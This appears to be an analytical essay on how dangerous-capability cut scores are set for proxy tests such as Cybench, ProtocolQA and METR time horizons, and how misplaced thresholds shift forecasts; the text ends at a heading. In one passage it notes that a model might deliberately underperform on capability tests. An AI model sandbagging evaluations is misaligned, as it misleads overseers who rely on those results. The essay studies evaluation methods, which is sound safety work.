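# Which test score means real danger? Locating hazard thresholds on proxy benchmarks for AI models

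## Hazard thresholds, proxy tests and the claim that a model is not capable enough

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for the ability to help someone cause large-scale harm, chiefly through cyberattacks and through biological or chemical weapons. Because the real activities are too dangerous to try, developers use proxy tests, which are harmless tasks that draw on some of the same skills, such as staged hacking exercises and questions about laboratory technique. They treat the score as a sign of what the model could do in a real case. But no developer or researcher has yet shown, for any proxy test in use, which score marks the point at which a model would help someone do serious damage.

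OpenAI's cyber results from 2025 show how hard it is to tell from a test score whether a model is dangerous. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* presents the company's rising scores alongside a description of the level that worries it: a model that can write working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or that gives real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. A model that scores 76% might be well past that level or nowhere near it. The same is true of a model that solves a given share of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, or of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI decided to plan as though each new model could reach the worrying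 level, which is a reasonable precaution when the percentage alone shows so little about how dangerous a model is.

### The tests

Most cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the test-taker breaks into a purpose-built target to find a "flag", usually a random string hidden in the system. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, write that these exercises are useful because designers can set them at many levels of difficulty and a program can mark them by checking for the flag. Cybench collects 40 such challenges from past competitions. A cyber range is a larger test, in which an AI agent (a model that acts over many steps with software tools) works through a simulated network to reach a final objective. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a 32-step range, built to resemble a corporate network,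 as a proxy for real attack capability. They consider it the best public proxy, but note that it does not directly estimate how often real cybercrime would succeed.

The biological tests mostly consist of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical troubleshooting in virology, which specialists tend to learn in the lab. ProtocolQA, part of the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, consists of multiple-choice questions about how to correct an error in a laboratory procedure. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

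METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, reports time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The tasks are mostly ordinary software work, so a long time horizon indicates a general ability to complete long tasks, and treating it as a measure of danger requires further argument.

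A score on any of these tests depends on how much effort evaluators put into capability elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra training and a larger computing budget. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. To interpret a score, evaluators often compare it with a human baseline, the score of people of stated expertise on the same test under stated conditions. Tests also reach saturation, when models score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them and a further rise in real capability barely changes the score.

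### How developers word their thresholds

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and many name the capabilities that would make it add safeguards or stop.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. In biology, a model is High if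 it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. The harms the framework covers are the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI was still classifying models under the framework in September 2026, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

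Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by uplift, which is how much more a person or group can achieve with an AI model than without it. Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2 (formerly CBRN-3 and CBRN-4), are also based on consequences. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described the exact level as "not clear at present", and it dropped the category in version 3.0, from February 2026.

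None of these thresholds includes a test score, and they are not all of the same type. Anterola and colleagues class Google DeepMind's threshold as outcome-oriented and OpenAI's as capability-oriented, and they note that the same model could be High under OpenAI's threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's. For example, a model might automate attacks on defended systems but add little to the world's losses because few criminals have access to it. To apply OpenAI's threshold, an evaluator has to infer from a test score what the model could do against real systems. Applying Google DeepMind's also requires some estimate of how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do.

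OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are levels of performance chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical. The framework does not include figures for them. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory trials. It then makes a recommendation based on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

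### Hazard threshold, link curve, cut score

The hazard threshold is the level of real-world effect at which someone judges the risk unacceptable without further safeguards. The cut score is the proxy test score that evaluators take to correspond to that threshold. The link curve is the relation between a model's proxy test score and its real-world effect.

Let *s* be a model's score, *E*(*s*) the effect of a model with that score, and *h* the hazard threshold. The cut score *s\** is the lowest score at which *E*(*s*) reaches *h*. As a hypothetical example, if *h* is a rise of ten percentage points in a novice attacker's chance of success, and models cause that rise once they score 60% on some test, then *s\** is 60%. In practice, evaluators measure *s* quite well and somebody chooses *h* by judgment, but nobody knows *E*.

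There may be no single *E*. A model's effect depends on who uses it, with what tools and against which defences, so the curve can move even if the test stays the same. Two models with equal scores can also differ in the skills behind them. Goemans and colleagues similarly warn that, because skills interact, a score added up over many tasks may not represent the full breadth of real-world capability.

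Goemans and colleagues decline to give *h* a numerical value because they think evaluators cannot at present assess quantitative risk thresholds for AI reliably, and that tying test results to such a number would suggest more rigour than anyone has. They also leave the level of acceptable risk to others, since it depends on a model's benefits too. This seems honest, but a threshold stated in words has to be specific enough to test. An experimenter can measure quite a lot under "Does not raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice", but nothing under "No unacceptable cyber risk".

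### The inability argument

Developers use their test results as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have long had safety cases. The simplest one for an AI model rests on an inability claim, the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause a given unacceptable harm even with every safeguard removed. Other safety cases argue that safeguards would stop the harm, that the model would not choose to cause it, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for the system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the inability argument roughly as follows.

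1. A red team, people who play the attacker, lists the strategies by which users or the model itself could bring about the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks such that a model that cannot do them cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The model cannot do the tasks, even after evaluators fine-tune it (train it further) for that purpose.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
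5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as the safety case is meant to hold, even as it learns or as others modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real attackers and with the model.

Step 3 implicitly introduces a cut score. "Cannot do the tasks" has a clear meaning when there is only one task, as in one example from Clymer and colleagues, where the model either sets up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, or doesn't. (Even there, someone would have to decide how to treat a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts.) It is not clear what the phrase means for a set of several hundred questions. For the threat of terrorists who ask a chatbot for bioweapon instructions, the example task is to get more than 50% on a set of related questions, and the paper gives no reason for choosing 50%. The table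 is only an illustration, so it would be unfair to make much of the figure. But the argument does need someone to show that a model scoring 49% is no use to a terrorist, and none of the six steps mentions this. This requirement could be read into step 2, but nearly the whole argument would then depend on that step.

Clymer and colleagues offer some protection with what they call a margin of safety. Developers test the model on easier versions of a dangerous task and show that it fails even when the task is much easier than the real one. This is convincing for a model as weak as GPT-2, from 2019. The argument is harder to make for a model closer to the hazard threshold, because estimating the margin requires knowing roughly where that threshold is.

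Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, make the cut score explicit. Their template starts from the objective that a model pose no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. They work through one in which the AI helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They reason that developers should check the easiest routes to harm, since a model that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones. Two sets of capture-the-flag challenges serve as proxy tests, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The evaluation may be fully automated, automated with a human overseer, or an experiment in which people do the tasks with the model's help. The result supports the claims at the bottom of the argument, and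 if every claim holds, it follows that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

The cut score in this template is a human baseline. "Cannot uplift" means that a non-expert with the model does not reach the level of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". A sample claim at the lowest level is that the model did not outscore the apprentice on the test set. Goemans and colleagues treat the adequacy of this baseline as a separate claim that the developer must support. They would prefer experiments in which non-experts and apprentices attempt the challenges with only internet search. Failing that, they would accept specialists' estimates, which a developer could gather through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probabilities.

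This is an improvement, but it still leaves two gaps in the argument. The first is between the apprentice's score and the apprentice's usefulness in an actual attack. Goemans and colleagues concede that volunteers in a study may have neither the motives nor the practical constraints of criminals. The second is between "as good as an apprentice" and "unacceptable risk". To close this gap, the template relies on an outside judgment about how much harm apprentices could do and how much of it society should tolerate.

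They list other ways for the argument to fail. A company under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly. Evaluators may elicit too little, or a state attacker may fine-tune the model on private data about vulnerabilities that no evaluator has seen. A model might, hypothetically, underperform on purpose. For weak elicitation and unseen data, they propose a "sufficiently conservative" capability threshold, in effect a cut score low enough to absorb the error. However, the evaluator knows neither the size of that error nor the score at which real danger begins.

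### What follows when the claim fails

If a dangerous strategy requires a certain skill, a model without that skill cannot carry it out, but a model with the skill may still lack something else the strategy requires. Clymer and colleagues write that developers can easily provide evidence of a dangerous capability by showing that a model performs an array of proxy tasks. That seems right for tasks that closely resemble the real activity, such as a long attack on a realistic network. It seems too hasty for a multiple-choice test, where a high score may show only that the model meets one of the requirements.

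In some range of scores, a developer can no longer claim that a model is incapable but cannot demonstrate that it is dangerous either. Much of recent practice falls in this range. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, says of the company's model Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company had gathered more evidence and placed the model at Critical, making it the first model at that level. The company explained the designation in terms of what Astra can do to well-protected systems when it has the right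 tools and access.

### Early warning scores and hazard scores

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose systems trail the leaders. A developer that adopts it commits to publishing "early warning thresholds", rule-out scores below which it is confident that a model has not reached the hazard threshold. It also publishes "hazardous capability indicators", its best estimate of how a model would score if it had reached the hazard threshold. An indicator that takes the form of a benchmark score is therefore an estimate of the cut score. Some evaluators also want a rule-in score, above which they conclude that the dangerous capability is present. A cautious rule-in score would be higher than the estimated cut score.

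The gap between the score that rules a capability out and the score that rules it in depends on how much evaluators know about the link curve. In an invented example, evaluators think the true cut score is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 90%, so their best estimate is 65%. If they accept a 5% chance of error, they can rule the capability out only below 42.5% and rule it in only above 87.5%. A model that scores 55% is ten points below the best estimate but still has a 30% chance of having passed the hazard threshold, which is too high to support a claim that it lacks the capability. If someone measured the link curve exactly, the best estimate and both limits would equal the true cut score, *s\**.

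METR's template leaves these thresholds blank, as is normal for a template. Its table of "pre-hazard thresholds", low scores on cheap public tests that trigger fuller evaluation, has no values for ProtocolQA or BioLP-Bench, which both test knowledge of laboratory protocols. METR does give reference scores, such as 79% for human experts on ProtocolQA, and instructs developers to set their thresholds significantly below them. The definitions of the hazard thresholds are also blank, with a placeholder for the developer to explain how it arrived at them. For unfinished private tests, METR suggests that expert performance, or the degree of uplift to human performance, could define the early warning threshold. Expert performance gives a developer a figure to use, but it doesn't show how much harm would follow from a model that matches it.

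A developer who adopts the template also works out how scores rise with training compute, estimates from this when its models will pass the pre-hazard thresholds, and discusses the estimate with an outside auditor every three to six months. The forecast uses whatever figure the developer wrote in the template's blank as the threshold.

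## How a misplaced threshold shifts a forecast

A safety case built on an inability claim lasts only until about when the developer's models reach the cut score. If the developer has misplaced the cut score, its forecast of that date is wrong too. A simple model illustrates the size of the error, though it isn't meant to represent any forecaster's method.

### The expiry date

Suppose that the best model's score on a proxy test rises in a straight line:

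s(t) = s₀ + βt

Here s₀ is today's score, t is time in years and β is the gain per year. Evaluators use a cut score c, which may differ from the true cut score, *s\**. The inability claim expires when the score reaches c, which takes

T = (c − s₀)/β

In an invented example, a model scores 40 points and gains 10 points a year, so it reaches a threshold of 70 in three years. If the true threshold is 60, the model reaches it a year before the developer expects. Misplacing the threshold by x points moves the date by x/β years, where β is the number of points gained per year, so the same error shifts the date more when progress is slow.

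All three inputs are uncertain. Write σ(c), σ(s₀) and σ(β) for the standard deviations of their errors. A small change in c or s₀ moves T by 1/β years per point, and a small change in β moves it by T/β per unit. If the errors are independent, the variance of T (the square of its standard deviation) is therefore roughly

Var(T) ≈ [σ(c)² + σ(s₀)²]/β² + T²σ(β)²/β²

Errors in the cut and in today's score count equally, and their effect is the same whether the forecast is for next month or ten years from now. The effect of an error in the trend grows with time, which is why the last term contains T². The trend error matters little for a threshold that models are about to reach, but it can far outweigh the other two errors for a distant one.

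The errors in c and s₀ may not be independent. If evaluators set the cut by running a model of known danger through the same test, a flaw that inflates every score raises both c and s₀, and its effect mostly cancels out. It doesn't cancel if they took the cut from outside the test, for example by deciding that "a month of human work" is the dangerous level.

### Time horizons

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so they follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is one step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. If H is today's horizon, C is the threshold horizon and d is the doubling time, then the time until the threshold is reached is T = d × log₂(C/H). Misplacing the threshold by a factor of k shifts the forecast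 date by d × log₂(k), however far away the threshold is.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. If the best model had a time horizon of 5 hours and the hazard threshold were 40 hours, the model would be three doublings away. It would reach the threshold in 267 days at the faster rate and 393 at the slower, a difference of 126 days. If the true threshold could be either 40 hours or 320, that eightfold uncertainty would add another three doublings, or 267 to 393 days, to the range of possible dates. The two doubling times differ by 42 days, so the threshold would have to be about six to nine doublings away before uncertainty about the growth rate shifted the date as much as uncertainty about the threshold.

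Today's score is also uncertain. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which copies METR's data file, gives about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 60.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes most of this uncertainty to the choice of tasks, which often accounts for a factor of two in either direction. The post also reports that correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that leaving out the tasks METR has published lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. The table converts errors of these sizes into days.

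| Error | Doublings | Shift in the date, at 89 to 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Cut wrong by a factor of two | 1.0 | 89–131 days |
| Cut wrong by a factor of eight | 3.0 | 267–393 days |
| Today's horizon corrected down by 20% | 0.3 | 29–42 days |
| Opus 4.6 without METR's public tasks | 0.7 | 66–97 days |
| Opus 4.5 at the top of its range | 1.2 | 106–156 days |
| Opus 4.6 at the top of its range | 2.3 | 208–306 days |

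Suppose that evaluators know the cut to within a factor of two either way (one standard deviation), that the cut is three doublings away, and that the doubling time is 131 days, for which METR gives a range of 107 to 161. If METR's ranges are 95% intervals, the cut contributes a standard deviation of 131 days, the trend about 41, and today's score about 70 when the forecast starts from Opus 4.5. The variance formula adds the squares of these errors, which gives a total standard deviation of about 154 days. The cut accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance. When the forecast starts from Opus 4.6, today's score contributes about 117 days, almost as much as the cut. A forecaster can reduce the error from today's score by starting from the fitted trend instead of one model. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the newest models are poor starting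 points anyway.

### A cut that moved

A forecast about programming shows how changing a threshold can shift a predicted date. The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. This is not a hazard threshold, but the forecast has the same structure. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought the milestone required, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his current estimate of four months per doubling. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, but he had also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months, and the group had added new models. He said he lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may well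 be a sensible update, but it shows how loosely the milestone is tied to any particular horizon.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project said it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling of "uplift minus 1" every five months. Together, these put the milestone about 21 months away. If it instead requires an uplift of 32, as in the group's full model, it arrives only three and a half months later.

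Much of the uncertainty has moved to today's score. Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.04 would add 23 months to the forecast, and starting from 4 would subtract eight months. The group acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure than speed-ups. The switch still seems worthwhile, because an experimenter can measure today's speed-up with enough effort, but the horizon at which a company would dismiss its engineers can't be measured until a company does so.

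The straight line itself may be wrong. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, and METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that the one parameter controlling this in the AI Futures model can move the forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises that sensitivity and proposes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings then take 355 days, the next three take 259, and the horizon becomes infinite after about three and a half years. On such a path, a misplaced threshold shifts the forecast date by less the further away the threshold is. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the second three take 577 days, so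 the same factor-of-eight error there shifts the date by more than a year and a half.

### Percentage scores

A percentage score can't keep rising in a straight line, because it would pass 100%. So forecasters commonly fit an S-shaped curve, which becomes a straight line when the score p is converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a score of 50% is 0, 80% is 1.39 and 95% is 2.94.

Suppose the best model scores 60% and gains 1.5 log-odds units a year, an invented rate. It reaches 80% in about 0.65 years and 95% in about 1.7. Moving the threshold from 80% to 95% therefore delays the forecast date by about a year, which is longer than the model takes to climb from 60% to 80%. Someone who extended today's rate in raw percentage points would expect 95% in just under a year.

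METR's statistical model gives some support to the invented rate. In this model, the log-odds that an AI model completes a given task rise linearly with the logarithm of its time horizon. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies that each doubling of the time horizon adds about 0.41 log-odds units. At METR's two doubling times, the log-odds would rise by between 1.15 and 1.7 units a year for tasks of a single length, if later models have the same slope.

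The last few tasks on a test therefore have a large effect on the forecast. On the 40 challenges of Cybench, with progress of 1.5 units a year, raising the cut from 32 solved to 33 adds 40 days to the forecast, while raising it from 38 to 39 adds almost six months. Faulty tasks make the effect larger. METR notes that a benchmark with broken or unfair tasks could saturate at 98%. If such tasks capped a test at 96%, the wait for a cut of 80% would barely change, but the wait for 95% would grow from 1.7 years to 2.7, and no model would ever reach a cut of 97%.

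In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and then used an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. They called 90% "an arbitrary marker of strong performance". Progress was faster than they predicted. Anthropic runs 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved all 35. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the gains from letting models compute for longer on each problem, so the error was probably in the trend. Even an accurate date would not have shown whether 90% on Cybench is a dangerous score.

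Their interval reaches much further after December 2026 than before it because the calculation divides by an uncertain β. In the invented example, a rate of 2 units a year instead of 1.5 makes the 95% date five months earlier, but a rate of 1 makes it ten months later. The variance formula treats early and late errors alike, so it misses this long tail of late dates. It is safer to draw c, s₀ and β at random many times and look at the spread of the resulting dates. Pimpale and colleagues did something similar by refitting their curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data.

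They also show how much capability elicitation can change today's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved around 33% with their simple agent software and 62.2% with the best public software. At the invented rate, that gap equals 0.8 years of progress. In their own forecasts, weak elicitation delayed the date of reaching 90% by about two years on SWE-bench Verified and by six months on Cybench.

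### The slope of the link curve

The uncertainty in the cut comes from the hazard threshold h and the link curve E(s), because the true cut score is the solution of E(*s\**) = h. If someone changes h by a small amount δh, the cut moves by approximately

δs\* ≈ δh/E′(s\*)

where E′ is the slope of the link curve, the extra real-world effect per extra point of score. Take again the hypothetical threshold of a ten-point rise in a novice attacker's chance of success. If each point of score adds one percentage point to that chance, an error of two percentage points in h moves the cut by two points. If each point of score adds only a tenth of a percentage point, the same error moves the cut by 20 points. That could be the difference between a cut of 60% and one of 80%, or about eight months at the rate used above.

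An error in measuring the effect misplaces the cut just as an error in h does. On the flat stretch, an experiment that measures the effect to within five percentage points can place the cut only to within 50 points of score, which is hardly better than no measurement. This is a reason to look for proxy tests whose scores change with the real effect near the hazard threshold, even if they are otherwise cruder or more expensive.

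The link curve may have flat stretches. METR says that "doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation". An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes more human work to fix. METR adds that some tasks are only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more. For such tasks, the curve might stay nearly flat over most of the test and then climb steeply.

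When the curve is very steep, the formula also gives a precise cut that is hard to use, because a harmless model and a dangerous one may score within a point or two of each other, and ordinary error in measuring s₀ obscures the difference. This happens as a test approaches saturation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview were close to saturated, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

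Models with equal scores can have different effects, and the same model can be far more useful for one kind of work than for another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Some hacking resembles the easily checked tasks, because an exploit either runs or fails. If an attack of this kind needs a fixed amount of work, a threshold based on the expected factor of 4 would be five times too high, and the warning would come 207 to 304 days late. These are one researcher's rough estimates, but even half that error would matter.

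If the effect varies this much at a given score, the link curve is a band instead of a line. More precise testing can't shrink σ(c) below the width of the band. To reduce it further, evaluators would have to add information about the kind of attack or choose a test that more closely resembles it.

The curve could also fall in places. For example, novices might check a mediocre model's advice but trust a better model's confident mistakes and fail. The equation E(s) = h may then have several solutions. A developer can still rely on the lowest one, because every model scoring below it stays under the hazard threshold. But the developer can't conclude that every model scoring higher is dangerous, so a rule-in score would need other evidence.

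### How far below the best estimate to put the cut

Since evaluators don't know *s\**, they have to choose which way to err. If c is above *s\**, the alarm comes late, after models have become dangerous. If c is below it, the alarm comes early, and the developer pays for safeguards or delays a release before it needs to. Suppose that each point of lateness costs L and each point of earliness costs A. Let F(c) be the probability, in the evaluators' judgment, that the true cut lies below c. Raising c by one small step adds L to the cost with probability F(c) and saves A with probability 1 − F(c). It pays to keep raising c until the two balance, at

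F(c) = A/(A + L)

The best cut is therefore the A/(A + L) quantile of the evaluators' beliefs about where the true cut lies. If earliness and lateness are equally bad, it is the median. If lateness is 19 times as bad, it is the 5th percentile, because 1/(1 + 19) is 0.05. Shopkeepers face the same trade-off when they decide how much perishable stock to order, and operations researchers call it the newsvendor problem.

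In the earlier invented case, where the true cut is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 90%, this means setting the cut at 42.5% instead of the best estimate of 65%. The lower cut reduces the chance of a late alarm from 50% to 5%. If each point of lateness does 19 times as much harm as each point of earliness, it also reduces the expected harm by about four fifths. But the alarm comes 23 points too early on average, compared with 6 for the 65% cut (counting late alarms as zero). If the score rises by 1.5 log-odds units a year, the developer has to act about seven months sooner. With a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, the best cut would be the 20th percentile, or 50%.

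Nobody has measured this ratio for AI, and it depends on what the alarm triggers. If reaching a low score on a preliminary test only triggers fuller testing, as with METR's pre-hazard thresholds, an early alarm does little harm and the threshold should be very low. The threshold must also leave room for growth between tests. METR's template calls for a full evaluation at least every six months, or sooner if effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) has grown fourfold. In six months a time horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 to 4.1 at the two doubling times, so a developer that tests only twice a year would have to lower a time-horizon threshold by about that factor, in addition to any other reduction.

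The quantile is the same whether harm rises in proportion to points of score or to months, as long as the trend is known and upward. The best cut changes if the harm isn't proportional to the error in either unit. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't take them back, so being slightly late may be nearly as bad as being very late. A fixed penalty of that kind is a reason to set the cut below the quantile, and so is harm that grows faster than the delay. The harm from being early can also jump, for instance if a long pause lets a less careful competitor take the lead, and this is a reason to set the cut higher.

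The rule also depends on the low tail of the evaluators' beliefs, which is probably the part they know least about. Suppose one evaluator gives a 10% chance that the true cut is between 20% and 40%, and otherwise agrees with the rest. Her best estimate falls only from 65% to 61.5%, but her 5th percentile falls from 42.5% to 30%, so she would have the developer act more than four months earlier.

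## Cut-off scores set by developers and evaluators

Developers and evaluators who publish a cut-off score for a biology test have mostly taken it from a human baseline. That baseline measures how well specialists do on an exam, whereas the hazard threshold concerns what a novice could achieve in a laboratory.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not give figures for its indicative thresholds, but the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model family's testing and safeguards, gives figures for seven biology tests. The family consists of Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

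| Level | Test | Cut score | Where the figure comes from | Best GPT-5.6 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.5% |
| High | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 43.5% |
| High | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 84.1% |
| High | TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | 48.0% |
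| Critical | Predicting how well altered virus shells package DNA | 0.600 (rank correlation) | Expert guidance | 0.529 |
| Critical | Picking out proteins that bind to a target | 30% | Survey of 20 experts, plus staff judgment | Below 30% |
| Critical | Designing DNA that binds to a given protein | 90% wins over a free design program | Survey of 20 experts, plus staff judgment | Below 90% |

For the High tests, OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge gained at the bench. A model that troubleshoots better than four in five experts might supply that skill. The GPT-5.6 family passed three of the four cut scores. OpenAI treated all three models as High as a precaution, but said laboratory trials might change this conclusion.

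This reasoning doesn't establish how many passes are enough. If a novice's helper had to match experts at troubleshooting published protocols, the one failure, on ProtocolQA, would by itself support an inability claim, whatever the other tests showed. OpenAI evidently weighs the scores together and doesn't treat any of the four skills as a strict requirement.

The tacit-knowledge result depends on how evaluators count refusals. OpenAI reports one score with refusals marked wrong and another with refusals marked correct, the second to avoid underestimating a model that refuses questions it could answer. GPT-5.4 scored 65% with refusals marked wrong, which is below the 80% cut-off, and 83.8% with refusals marked correct, which is above it.

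For the Critical tests, OpenAI relied on judgment instead of a human baseline. For the protein test, it argues that biological projects have many steps and errors compound, so a model is most likely to change what is possible once its success rate at each step is fairly high. This supports a high cut score but doesn't explain the choice of 30%. Each task offers five candidate proteins, one of which binds, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. At 30%, a laboratory would need an average of 3.3 attempts per success instead of five. That is a useful improvement, but it isn't obvious why it would mark the point at which an expert could build a new kind of threat. The 90% win rate has a different weakness, because it measures how often the model's design beats the other program's, but not by how much.

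These cut scores are also hard to use in a forecast. On the virus-shell test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.528 and Sol scored 0.529. Two models are too few to fit a trend, and at that rate of gain it would take 71 more releases to reach 0.600.

### The yellow lines

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models and proposed "yellow lines", early-warning levels at which a developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. The yellow lines use safety scores, which fall as a model becomes more dangerous. The paper's "red lines" mark intolerable outcomes, at which a developer should suspend development or release.

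The line for troubleshooting laboratory protocols is an error rate of 41.3%, the experts' average on two tests. Experts score 38.4% on BioLP-bench, where the task is to find the mistake that would make a protocol fail, and 79% on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, so their error rates are 61.6% and 21%. A model enters the yellow zone when its own average error rate falls below 41.3%, which means its average accuracy is above 58.7%.

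Averaging lets a strong result on one test make up for a weak result on the other. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% on BioLP-bench, which beat the experts, and 64.8% on ProtocolQA, which was well below them. Its average error rate was 45%, just outside the yellow zone. A model with a perfect ProtocolQA score and only 17.4% on BioLP-bench would be exactly on the zone's boundary. Shanghai AI Lab put little effort into elicitation, and warned that the best models might already have crossed the boundary if it had done more.

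The 55% line for hazardous biological knowledge is harder to defend because the underlying score averages error rates on two knowledge tests with refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. A model that answered every knowledge question wrongly and refused nothing would score 50%, as would a model that answered every question correctly and refused every harmful request. Both would be in the yellow zone. The chemistry line of 51.3% uses the same kind of score. Such a composite may be useful for describing a finished product, but it can't serve as the cut score for an inability claim, which assumes that the safeguards are gone.

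In cybersecurity, Shanghai AI Lab recommended a safety score threshold of 0.6 on Cybench, based on its own test results rather than a human baseline. If the safety score is the share of challenges that a model fails, this threshold means solving 40% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic runs, which would put it far past the threshold. The laboratory describes its biology and chemistry thresholds as only a preliminary reference, and asks for detailed threat modelling before anyone sets better ones.

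### What moves a human baseline

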